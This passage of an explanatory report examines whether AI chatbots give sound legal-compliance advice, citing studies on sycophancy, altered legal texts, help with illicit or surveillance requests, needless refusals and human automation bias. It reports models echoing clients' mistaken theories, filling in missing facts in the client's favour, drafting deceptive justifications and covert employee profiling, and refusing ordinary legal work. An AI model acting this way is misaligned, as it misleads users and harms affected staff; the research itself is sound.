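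Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create "a false sense of compliance". On average, 65% of the sentences in the questionnaires' reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", and the reports often did not show whether the law was uncertain or the user had left out a relevant fact. Tao and colleagues recommend that a report give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the answer. For the repair company, this could mean telling the manager that tracking vans during working hours may be lawful, but that the answer would change if the app kept logging after the technicians went home.

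## Tests of whether models correct the person asking

The documents in AIReg-Bench described their systems candidly and contained no request for a particular verdict. The manager at the repair company, however, left out the evening logs, presented the tracking as a safety measure and hoped to hear "yes". A good adviser would question that account, and might also raise a problem the manager had not thought of. Researchers have tested models on both tasks, though mostly in lawsuits, criminal cases and requests for technical help. The results are poor enough that a firm should not count on a chatbot to correct it.

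### How models learn to agree

Companies train chatbots partly by having people choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a more accurate one, the chatbot learns to agree. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) traces this tendency, called sycophancy, to this kind of training, citing earlier research.

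The problem may be worse for legal questions, because someone without legal training can tell whether an answer is clear and encouraging but often not whether it is right. Users' ratings of New York's chatbot had the same weakness.

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim, such as a manager's statement that the GDPR does not apply to small firms. Sycophancy is harder to notice when the manager's statement is true but the legal conclusion drawn from it is unchecked. The repair company's manager wrote, correctly, that everyone had signed a consent form. A model can assume from this that the consent is valid, explain correctly what valid consent allows, and draft a notice that relies on it. Every sentence about the law may be accurate, but the answer rests on a premise the model never checked. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "professionally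 packaged error".

Sycophancy differs from leniency, which models showed in AIReg-Bench even though no asker had expressed a view.

### How DLawBench works

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from 461 published court decisions, 264 Chinese and 197 American. For each case, legal annotators wrote two versions of the facts, one giving the client's beliefs in everyday language and the other giving the court's findings. In 3,800 of the 5,532 pairs, the court rejected, corrected or declined to accept the client's version.

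Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the client and sees only the client's beliefs. The model under test plays the lawyer. It starts with a short opening statement and can send the client up to ten messages before it must write a memo on the case. A panel of models then compares the conversation and the memo with the court record. The lawyer's instructions include a warning to treat the client's account as belief, not established truth. The repair company's manager probably wouldn't give a chatbot that warning.

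The main score is the average of the share of facts that the memo treats in line with the court's findings and the share of expert-chosen points of legal analysis that it addresses. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 26 models, at 0.562. A memo can miss several points and still give sound advice, so this score does not mean that the model reached the right conclusion in 56% of cases. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

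The scores of five of them, as percentages, show where they fell short:

| Model | Expected questions asked | Facts covered in the memo | Facts treated as the court did | Legal points addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.9 | 73.2 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5 | 73.0 | 53.1 | 34.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 33.1 |
| LegalOne-8B | 9.5 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 5.0 |

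LegalOne-8B, a small model specialized in law, came last. GPT-5.5 covered 83.7% of the facts but treated only 58.3% as the court did, so it got about a quarter of the facts wrong despite discussing them. Zhang and colleagues see such a gap as a sign of sycophancy, because the memo repeats the client's story uncorrected.

### A claim for an unpaid bonus

In one of the Chinese cases, a client believed an employer had underpaid their bonus by treating them as an accountant rather than a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the lawyer, asked sensible questions about the contract, the performance rules, the change of job and the salary records. Its memo covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But the model treated only 10% of the facts as the court did and addressed none of the expected legal points.

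The model accepted the client's theory that the employer owed unpaid wages. It treated an entry on a pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged the debt, and spent much of the memo on time limits and preserving evidence. It should first have established whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus, whether the job title determined the amount, and whether the client had worked for the same company throughout. The memo gave the client a plausible strategy for a claim that would probably fail.

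A check for invented facts would not have caught this, because the memo contained none. The pay slip exists, as do the repair company's consent forms, and the mistake in both cases is to assume that the document has the legal effect the client wants.

### Deferential and reluctant clients

Each case runs four times with the same facts but a different style of client each time. *Cooperative* clients are organized and answer fully. *Dependent* clients are anxious, know little about law and rely on the lawyer to lead. *Withdrawn* clients distrust the lawyer and give short, evasive answers. *Adversarial* clients push back when the lawyer questions them.

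Models gathered less information and reasoned less well with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Their performance fell less with adversarial clients, perhaps because clients who argue with the lawyer reveal a lot. Zhang and colleagues call it a paradox that models do worst with the clients who most need guidance.

When a client is withdrawn, a model may also fill in missing facts. In one case, a client complained about an online post that accused a family of child abuse, but avoided saying whether the child's face was masked or whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi-K2.6 wrote a memo that resolved both uncertainties in the client's favour, treating the accusation as fabricated and the child as identifiable.

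A manager at a small firm could resemble either type. One who knows no data-protection law will tend to follow the chatbot's lead, and one who suspects the evening logs are a problem may prefer not to mention them. None of the four styles covers a manager who gets an unwelcome answer, opens a new chat and asks again.

### How far to trust these scores

The gap between covering a fact and treating it correctly does not prove sycophancy, because a model could misjudge a fact either because the client influenced it or because it did not know the law. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same model the same facts with and without the client's theory and compare the two memos, which DLawBench does not do. The bonus case is persuasive because the memo follows the client's reasoning so closely, but Zhang and colleagues chose it to illustrate the problem.

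The annotators also chose clients whose position a court had at least partly rejected. A model that habitually challenges the client's position would therefore do better on the benchmark than with real clients, many of whom are right.

Annotators with legal training identified the simulated clients' intended style from anonymous excerpts 96.9% of the time. This shows that the four styles are distinct, but not that real clients behave like them. The simulated clients also represent people who sincerely believe their accounts, whereas a real manager may know that part of the story is missing.

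The judging panel agreed with the majority verdict of legal experts on 95.5% of the 422 items the experts checked. Those items concerned whether the lawyer had asked the expected questions and addressed the expected legal points. The experts did not check the panel's decisions on whether a memo had treated each fact correctly, and the finding on sycophancy depends most on those decisions.

For a firm with a question about personal data, the most worrying scores come from 20 American cases on privacy and data protection. GPT-5.5 scored 0.231 on them, and five other leading models scored between 0.165 and 0.185. These cases average almost 19 facts each, compared with 13.5 across the American cases, so a lawyer limited to ten messages has more to find out. The extra facts do not fully explain the low scores, because GPT-5.5 gathered nearly as much of the expected information in the privacy cases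 as in the property cases, where it scored 0.527. But 20 lawsuits are a small sample, and a lawsuit over past conduct differs from a firm's question about its plans. The models also could not search for the law, which many chatbots can now do.

### Asking for the missing facts

Instructing a model to ask more questions may not be enough to remedy this problem. The lawyer models in DLawBench had instructions to interview the client systematically, but even GPT-5.5 asked only 57.6% of the questions that experts considered necessary. A manager who tells a chatbot to "ask me anything you need to know" may likewise get too few questions.

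The choice of questions matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 asked three-quarters of the expected questions in the bonus case and still went wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a pattern of models asking questions that help complete the client's theory when they should test it. If the repair company's chatbot asked whether the signed forms were on file, the answer would only strengthen the manager's case. The chatbot would do better to ask what happens to a technician who refuses to sign.

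Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that most legal benchmarks cannot reveal this problem, because their questions come from legal experts who have already selected only the relevant facts. People without a lawyer bury important facts in a long story, leave them out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. When Lou and Shin altered a sample of law-exam questions to imitate two of these flaws, three models did worse.

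They also cite research outside law in which models filled in omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time and then answered. In another study they cite, training that improved models' reasoning made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked the necessary information. If the same is true of legal questions, a model could score higher on legal benchmarks while becoming more likely to guess at missing facts, such as whether the vans go home at night.

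Neutral wording might also help. The manager could have asked whether an employer may log its technicians' locations every minute, without mentioning safety or the company's hopes for the app. The model would then have less of the manager's view to echo. This is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is unknown because none of these studies compares a neutral question with a loaded one about the same facts. A neutral question that omitted the evening logs could also still get a wrong "permitted" answer, and the manager might trust that answer more for having asked carefully.

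### False authority in a document

A firm may give a model misleading legal material as well as a misleading account of the facts. The vendor of the call centre's "wellbeing analytics" might supply a compliance note that misquotes the AI Act, for example by adding general wellbeing to the exception for medical reasons. If the head of HR pastes the note into a chatbot, the model may rely on the misquotation or correct it.

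Molfetta and colleagues tested how models handle altered legal texts. They used 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, such as whether a regulation repeals an earlier one or extends its validity. The models answered first from memory, then with the genuine texts, and then with versions in which the researchers had changed details such as dates, scope or the relationship between rules. The altered texts never stated the wrong answer outright, and the instructions allowed models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

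Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, 97.5% with the genuine texts and 14.0% with the altered ones. The altered texts therefore caused it to get more than half of the questions wrong that it could answer correctly without them. With the altered texts, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the most resistant to altered texts, scoring 31.8% with them, compared with 13.4% for the much larger GPT-OSS 120B. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at rationalizing whatever they read. But Llama also benefited less from genuine texts, reaching only 68.0%, so it may make less use of documents of any kind.

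These results are weaker evidence of sycophancy than they may appear, because the false information came from a document rather than a person with an opinion. A skilfully forged regulation might also mislead a lawyer. The researchers present law as especially vulnerable, but five of the seven models also scored below 20% on medical questions with altered texts. Either way, a firm should check a vendor's quotations against the official text, which the EU publishes free online, rather than expect the chatbot to notice a changed date or exception.

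Molfetta and colleagues also offer some support for a different remedy, asking the model for the case against a plan. Some models did unexpectedly well when asked to pick out all the wrong answers instead of the right one. The researchers think looking for errors interrupts the tendency to agree. However, the scores they cite come from questions without any accompanying texts, so the models had no false authority to resist.

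The idea is still worth trying, since it takes only one more question. The manager could ask the chatbot to write the complaint that a technician's lawyer would send to the regulator. A model that follows instructions will produce objections even to a lawful plan, so the complaint would not show that the app is illegal. But it might mention dismissals or evening tracking, and the manager would then know which facts to check. A manager who wants approval has little reason to ask for the complaint, so the firm would do better to make the request a standard step or have someone outside the project make it.

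### Problems nobody asked about

Many legal problems arise in requests that do not mention the law. The repair company might have asked a model to design the tracking app without asking whether it was lawful. The company would then have learned of the problem only if the model raised it unprompted.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) built an older test, the EVIL benchmark, for *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*. They took descriptions of 269 types of offence from Chinese and American court judgments, rewrote them in the first person and added requests for help, making 5,747 instructions. For each response, they recorded whether the model avoided helping, whether it gave a warning or guidance, and whether it identified the correct legal risk.

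GPT-4o helped with about 43% of the instructions in both countries. It identified the correct legal risk in only 7.0% of the Chinese cases and 14.9% of the American ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it in 74.2% and 51.9%. Both models are now old. The instructions also describe crimes, which a model should recognize more easily than a breach of data-protection law.

Refusing to help and warning about the legal risk were separate skills. Llama 3.1 avoided helping in more than 80% of cases but almost never identified the legal risk, because it mostly gave a short refusal with no explanation. A manager who got such a reply would not learn what the risk was and might try another chatbot. DeepSeek-R1 identified the correct risk in 59.3% of the Chinese cases but avoided helping in only 55.7%, so it must sometimes have named the offence and helped anyway.

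Models also helped more when the user wanted a deceptive justification for unlawful conduct than when the user wanted help carrying it out. The difference ranged from about 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the country. A firm could use such help to launder an unlawful practice. If a technician complained about the evening logs, for example, the repair company might ask a chatbot to draft an explanation of why they had been necessary all along. Models were more helpful with non-violent offences than with violent ones and, in the Chinese cases, with offences that carried shorter sentences. Unlawful monitoring of staff is also non-violent, so models may help with it just as readily.

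When Wang and colleagues trained open models further on existing collections of safety examples, one common method made the models more likely to help with unlawful requests, and another brought limited improvement. AI companies have larger and newer collections, so their results may be better.

### Surveillance requests to ChatGPT

In a more recent study, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) put 55 plain requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. The requests covered surveillance tasks such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing monitoring software. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of them.

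One request, about monitoring fleet drivers, closely resembles the repair company's plan. ChatGPT recommended recording each vehicle's location every 30 seconds, putting cameras in the cabs and inferring the drivers' emotional state. In the EU, the AI Act would ban inferring their emotional state unless the employer could rely on the narrow exception for medical or safety reasons.

Of all 55 answers, 24 mentioned a legal, policy or ethical concern and 25 suggested an alternative that was lawful or better for privacy. Hussain and Vincent describe warnings as rare in the answers that gave help, but do not report a separate figure for these plain requests. Based on the totals, anywhere from two to 24 of the 33 helpful answers could have contained a warning, depending on how many of the other 22 did.

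A warning may not change much. Hussain and Vincent also asked ChatGPT to design a product that would covertly profile employees' psychology. It supplied a design that included an estimate of how likely each person was to make a formal complaint, and added disclaimers about complying with the GDPR and other laws. The GDPR generally requires an employer to tell staff how it uses their data, so covert profiling would probably violate it. A disclaimer that omits this conflict may do more harm than no disclaimer, because the firm can keep the answer as evidence that it considered the law. A useful answer would have started with the conflict and explained that the product could not remain covert.

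The figure of 33 out of 55 doesn't show how often ChatGPT helps with harmful surveillance, because the requests are not a representative sample and some could come from people with lawful purposes, such as a city planning traffic cameras. One person classified the answers, and OpenAI's website did not show which version of the model had produced them. The requests also asked for a single paragraph or for code, which left little room for legal caveats.

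Hussain and Vincent asked ChatGPT for technical help and did not ask whether the plans were lawful. It might have identified many of the problems if they had asked directly. A firm that uses a model to design a system should therefore ask separately which laws the design might break, preferably before the engineers start work.

### Needless refusal

A model can also be too cautious, for example by refusing to discuss an unlawful practice with a privacy officer who is trying to stop it. A refusal can have the same effect as a wrong "prohibited" answer if the firm gives up, even though the model may have given no view of the law.

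Some models refuse legal work more often when the user gives a professional reason for it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models of the kind that courts and law firms run on their own computers to keep documents confidential. The models had to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the paragraphs in English, and 69.0% when the prompt added that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court.

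The size of the problem depended heavily on the model and the language. In German, the same statement raised Llama's refusal rate only from 25.6% to 28.5%. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without it. The judgments describe violent and sexual crimes, which safety training teaches models to avoid, so a question about location tracking would probably cause fewer refusals. A firm that runs a small model on its own computers should still test it on ordinary legal work, with the job titles its staff would mention.

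Larger models can be too cautious about rules in general. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested models on constructed cases in which someone wants help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, such as a workplace rule that the employer changed retroactively. The 18 model configurations, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with the reason for doubting the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often did not help even then.

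Pattison and colleagues consider these refusals a failure of moral reasoning. An AI company could reply that the model has only the user's side of the story. If it accepts a user's claim that a rule is illegitimate, it may repeat the mistake Claude made in the bonus case. The researchers tried to meet this objection by keeping only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once. But they also worded the requests so that the model had to either help or refuse, and they excluded requests for help with a formal complaint. In real compliance work, explaining how to challenge a rule lawfully is often the best answer.

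These requests openly asked for help getting around a rule, whereas many of those in Hussain and Vincent's study asked for a technical design and mentioned no rule. The two studies used different models and methods, so their rates are not comparable. Together they suggest that a model's caution may depend too much on whether a request sounds like rule-breaking. A model might then refuse to help a technician get around an unfair tracking policy but design the tracking software when a manager asks for it.

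## How well professionals catch a wrong answer

A wrong "permitted" answer does no harm if someone catches the mistake. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how often compliance or privacy staff catch such mistakes. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately shown professionals wrong AI results. The professionals still made the right decision in about 20% to 96% of those cases, depending on the task and their experience.

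### Two forms of automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of mistake that the bias leads to. A professional makes a *commission error* by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an *omission error* by failing to act because the system didn't prompt them to.

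Suppose the home-repair company hired a privacy officer to check the chatbot's replies. The officer would make a commission error by approving the app because the chatbot had called the tracking lawful, despite having heard technicians complain about the evening logs. The officer would make an omission error by checking that the company had informed its staff and secured the data, as the reply advised, but never asking when the logging stops. The omission error is probably harder to avoid, because nothing in the reply looks wrong.

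Automation bias does not explain every wrong approval. An officer who had never learned the rules on consent might have approved the app without consulting a chatbot. Researchers measure the bias by comparing people who see wrong output with people who see correct output or none.

### Trials with law students

The trials closest to compliance work used law students and did not test whether the students could find planted errors. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial that four of the school's professors ran with about 100 students. Those who used AI to summarize unfamiliar legal sources did much better than those who worked without it, and they also did better on a later task in which nobody could use AI.

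Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes a final task in which all the students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Some students had evidently written a good analysis and then accepted changes that damaged it. The time limit may have contributed, and the professors advise lawyers not to use AI when they are rushed or tired.

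*AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a trial in which students using o1-preview without retrieval included hallucinations in their work, having either missed them or not checked for them. The trial does not show what share of the model's errors the students caught, which a firm would need to know.

### Radiologists and false reassurance

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart. The radiologists had no AI the first time. In the other sessions, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. Four of the 12 were cancers labelled "normal", an error similar to a chatbot saying that an unlawful plan is permitted.

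Without AI, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in an estimated 2.7% of their readings of those four cancers. When the AI result was "normal" and they believed it would stay in the patient's file, the figure rose to 33.0%. That second figure could plausibly lie between about 22% and 47%, because excluding a radiologist who had partly guessed the study's purpose left only 20 readings of these cancers per session. The same radiologists read the same images with and without AI, so a lack of skill cannot explain the difference.

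Bernstein and colleagues also cite an older study that shows omission errors. When software failed to flag a cancer on a mammogram, only 21% of readers using it reported a cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it.

Experience usually helps, but studies disagree about how much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

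Advanced trainees coped with wrong AI estimates much better than early-stage trainees in one study. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (October 2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The two groups differed most on cancers that the AI had rated too low, where early-stage residents chose correctly 48% of the time and advanced residents 96%.

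The advanced residents also recognized the bad estimates, giving them a median confidence of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage residents gave them 3. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings likewise swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. The groups were small (ten residents at each level, nine aneurysm readers), but the results suggest that a firm should choose a reviewer who knows the specific subject. A contracts lawyer who has never handled an employee monitoring question may be more like the early-stage residents when reviewing an answer to one.

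### Physicians and ChatGPT

A manager gets fluent paragraphs from an AI system, whereas the radiologists saw a label or a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of written advice of this kind. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

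Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation is probably larger, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

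Doctors seem less deferential in some trials in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The test could detect a general change in the notes, but not whether doctors caught particular errors.

Doctors may also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 of a model's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. If managers behave the same way, a model's correct warnings will stop fewer unlawful plans than its accuracy suggests.

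### How far the medical results carry over

Medical researchers are cautious about applying these results even to a neighbouring field, and compliance is much further away. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* acknowledges that its advice on ultrasound extrapolates from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, because nobody had run a comparable experiment on sonographers.

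Compliance reviewers would probably do worse than the radiologists. A reviewer may have only the manager's description and the model's reply, without anything equivalent to the radiologist's whole image. A firm may also never learn that a plan was unlawful, whereas a patient's later tests can reveal a missed cancer. Finally, the reviewer's colleagues usually hope the plan is permitted, while the radiologists had no reason to hope for a normal result.

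Other differences favour the compliance reviewer, who can take a day over a question, read the statute and call a technician. But reviewers may not take the trouble. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to check. To check an answer about the tracking app, a reviewer has to find out what the app does and then work out which rules apply, which is harder than looking at an X-ray again.

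It seems likely, then, that wrong answers will sway compliance reviewers too. The percentages from medicine are a much weaker guide to how often.

### When readers do not know the source

At the repair company, the engineers see a paragraph under "legal" with nothing to show that a chatbot wrote it. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, studied how people without legal training respond to such advice. Their three experiments had 288 participants in total, and the first two, with 178 participants, tested how willing people were to act on advice.

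In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK read legal problems about traffic, planning and property, with advice from either a lawyer or a language model. They rated from 1 to 9 how willing they were to act on the advice. Half of them knew who had written each answer. Those who did not know were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's, and a second experiment with 78 people found the same. In the third, 110 people could tell the lawyer's advice from the model's more often than chance.

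One problem concerned a neighbour who seemed about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer began with the general rule that demolition needs planning permission. The model cited a section on conservation areas, although the problem did not mention a conservation area. A reader could easily take the model's answer for the better one because it was more specific.

The experiments measured willingness on a nine-point scale rather than action, and preferring the model's advice would be reasonable if it were better. Still, they show that people may not need to believe in AI to rely on it. Lou and Shin add that people without lawyers are the least able to detect a model's errors, and may find a wrong answer even more credible if it matches what they already believed.

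### What court filings show

Court records show that errors also get past professionals in real work. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material. Demir puts the total by October 2026 at 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In the United States, about 40% of the cases involve lawyers and the rest involve people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

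In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in 2023. R Street's *Due Processing* reports similar mistakes by federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey, who withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and other errors.

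The database cannot show how often lawyers miss an AI error, because that rate depends on how many errors the models made in all the filings that lawyers prepared with them. It omits invented cases that lawyers delete before filing and those that nobody notices. Charlotin also leaves out allegations and cases that mention AI only in passing. The total could be rising because more lawyers use AI, because judges check filings more closely, or because lawyers check less.

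Even counts of the known cases vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797, respectively. Court filings also get more scrutiny than most compliance advice, because an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, whereas nobody has that role when a manager pastes an AI system's reply into a project file.

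### A thousand questions

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose a firm's staff ask a model 1,000 questions and it wrongly answers "permitted" to 5% of them, which makes 50 errors. If reviewers catch 40% of these, they stop 20 unlawful plans and let 30 through. In general:

errors that get through = questions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Both rates in the example are assumptions. The table keeps the 50 errors and varies the catch rate, using how often people in medical experiments decided correctly when the AI was wrong.

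| Catch rate | Errors that get through | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | Inexperienced radiologists, in *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| 40% | 30 | The example above |
| 48% | 26 | Early-stage residents shown risk estimates that were too low, in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues |
| 67% | About 17 | Radiologists shown "normal" on file, in Bernstein and colleagues |
| 96% | 2 | Advanced residents shown risk estimates that were too low, in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues |

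Halving the model's error rate would also cut the number of errors that get through from 30 to 15, the same as raising the catch rate from 40% to 70%. But Bernstein and colleagues presume that people defer more to a system they believe to be accurate. If reviewers trusted the better model so much that they caught only 10% of its errors, 22 or 23 would get through. The firm would then lose about half the benefit of the better model.

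Reviewing is also dull work. If the model answered "permitted" 700 times and 50 of those answers were wrong, 13 out of every 14 answers a reviewer checked would be correct. Firms could measure their own catch rate by adding a few answers they know to be false, as the medical researchers did, and withdrawing them before anyone acts on them.

### Second readers

If a second reviewer caught 40% of the errors the first one missed, the number getting through would fall from 30 to 18. But two reviewers who read the same misleading description may well miss the same problem.

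Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested four radiologists as second readers on mammograms from 220 women. Each radiologist reviewed the marks of a first reader, which was sometimes a person and sometimes an AI system. The first reader had missed a cancer in 52 of the readings, and the radiologists found it in 20 of these (38%). But they also dismissed 13 of the 316 cancers the first reader had found, so misses fell only from 52 to 45.

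The second readers were roughly twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading from the AI as one from a person, mainly because they corrected the AI's false alarms. In compliance, a false alarm would be a wrong "prohibited" answer. Knowing whether the first reader was a person or an AI also helped second readers correct errors, which they did in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. A firm can give its reviewers the same information at almost no cost by labelling each AI answer in its files as AI-generated.

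### Forming a view first

Another remedy is for reviewers to write down their own view before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points.

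This result does not show whether the remedy would help reviewers catch errors. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians using it, so deferring to it usually helped. If the advice were wrong, clinicians who answered before seeing it might do better than the others.

In the trial, clinicians who went first had to give the AI their answers, which could undermine the remedy. In 48% of a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Privacy officers should therefore keep their own first view out of the chat, or the model may simply repeat it.

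Recording the reviewer's independent view may also make it easier to disagree with the AI. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists went along with false alarms slightly less often when they believed that nobody would keep the AI's result (80.5% of the time, compared with 86.0%). They also missed fewer cancers, though that difference could have been chance. The researchers suggest that people hesitate to contradict a machine on the record. A firm should not delete advice it has relied on, but it can record the reviewer's independent view alongside it.

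### Checking the sources

Many firms could require reviewers to open every source that a model cites. Liu and colleagues divide citation errors into five types and explain which ones a database search can find. A search can show that a case does not exist or that its name does not match the reference. Someone has to read the decision to find a wrong page number, a misquotation or a real case that does not support the claim.

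A rule that requires only a working link would therefore miss the error in New York's answer about tips, which linked to a real page. Reviewers should have to identify the passage that supports the conclusion. That would not help the repair company much, because the chatbot's reply cited nothing and the main problem was a fact about the vans. Reviewers should also check the facts, preferably by asking someone who will be subject to the practice.

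### Warnings and Article 14

Warnings have had mixed results. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers told students that ChatGPT was unreliable at summarizing academic sources and at complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, so asking the model for an explanation is not a dependable remedy either.

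Personal experience of invented citations may prompt more checking than a warning does. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had come across none rated theirs at 2.8. The survey cannot show which came first, because students who check more will also find more invented citations.

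Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. As *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) points out, the requirement covers only high-risk systems. Annex III's list of these includes tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not a general chatbot that tells a manager whether an app is lawful. From December 2027, Article 14 would cover software that scores a call centre's customers for emotion, but not the chatbot that advised the firm to buy it.

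Knowing that AI can be wrong may also do little on its own to help professionals catch its errors. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores.

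## Automated privacy review at Meta and automated certification at Delve

In the medical experiments, a person always saw the AI's result before deciding what to do. Under a process Meta introduced in 2025, a product team can get an AI decision on privacy risks and launch without an expert reviewing it first. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a missed risk can affect billions of people. At Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance help, auditors allegedly signed reports without checking anything.

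### Human review at Meta

Meta's privacy reviews grew out of two settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The first, in 2012, concerned how the company handled users' personal information. The second, in 2019, cost Meta $5 billion and required it to review each new or modified product for privacy risks before launch and document its decisions.

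*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes how Meta's human review process worked, based on interviews and internal documents obtained by NPR, the American public broadcaster. Teams of reviewers asked whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. A product team could not release an update until the reviewers approved it.

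Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) explains that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start.

### From questionnaire to launch

The documents that Allyn and Bond obtained in May 2025 showed that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. To see where the new process could go wrong, suppose an Instagram team wants to suggest new contacts to people who spend time in the same places. The feature is invented, but the steps are those Allyn and Bond report:

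1. The team completes a questionnaire about the project. It might describe the feature as "better friend suggestions" and state, correctly, that the app already collects location data. Unless a question prompts it, the team may not mention that the feature could reveal a woman's new neighbourhood to a violent former partner.
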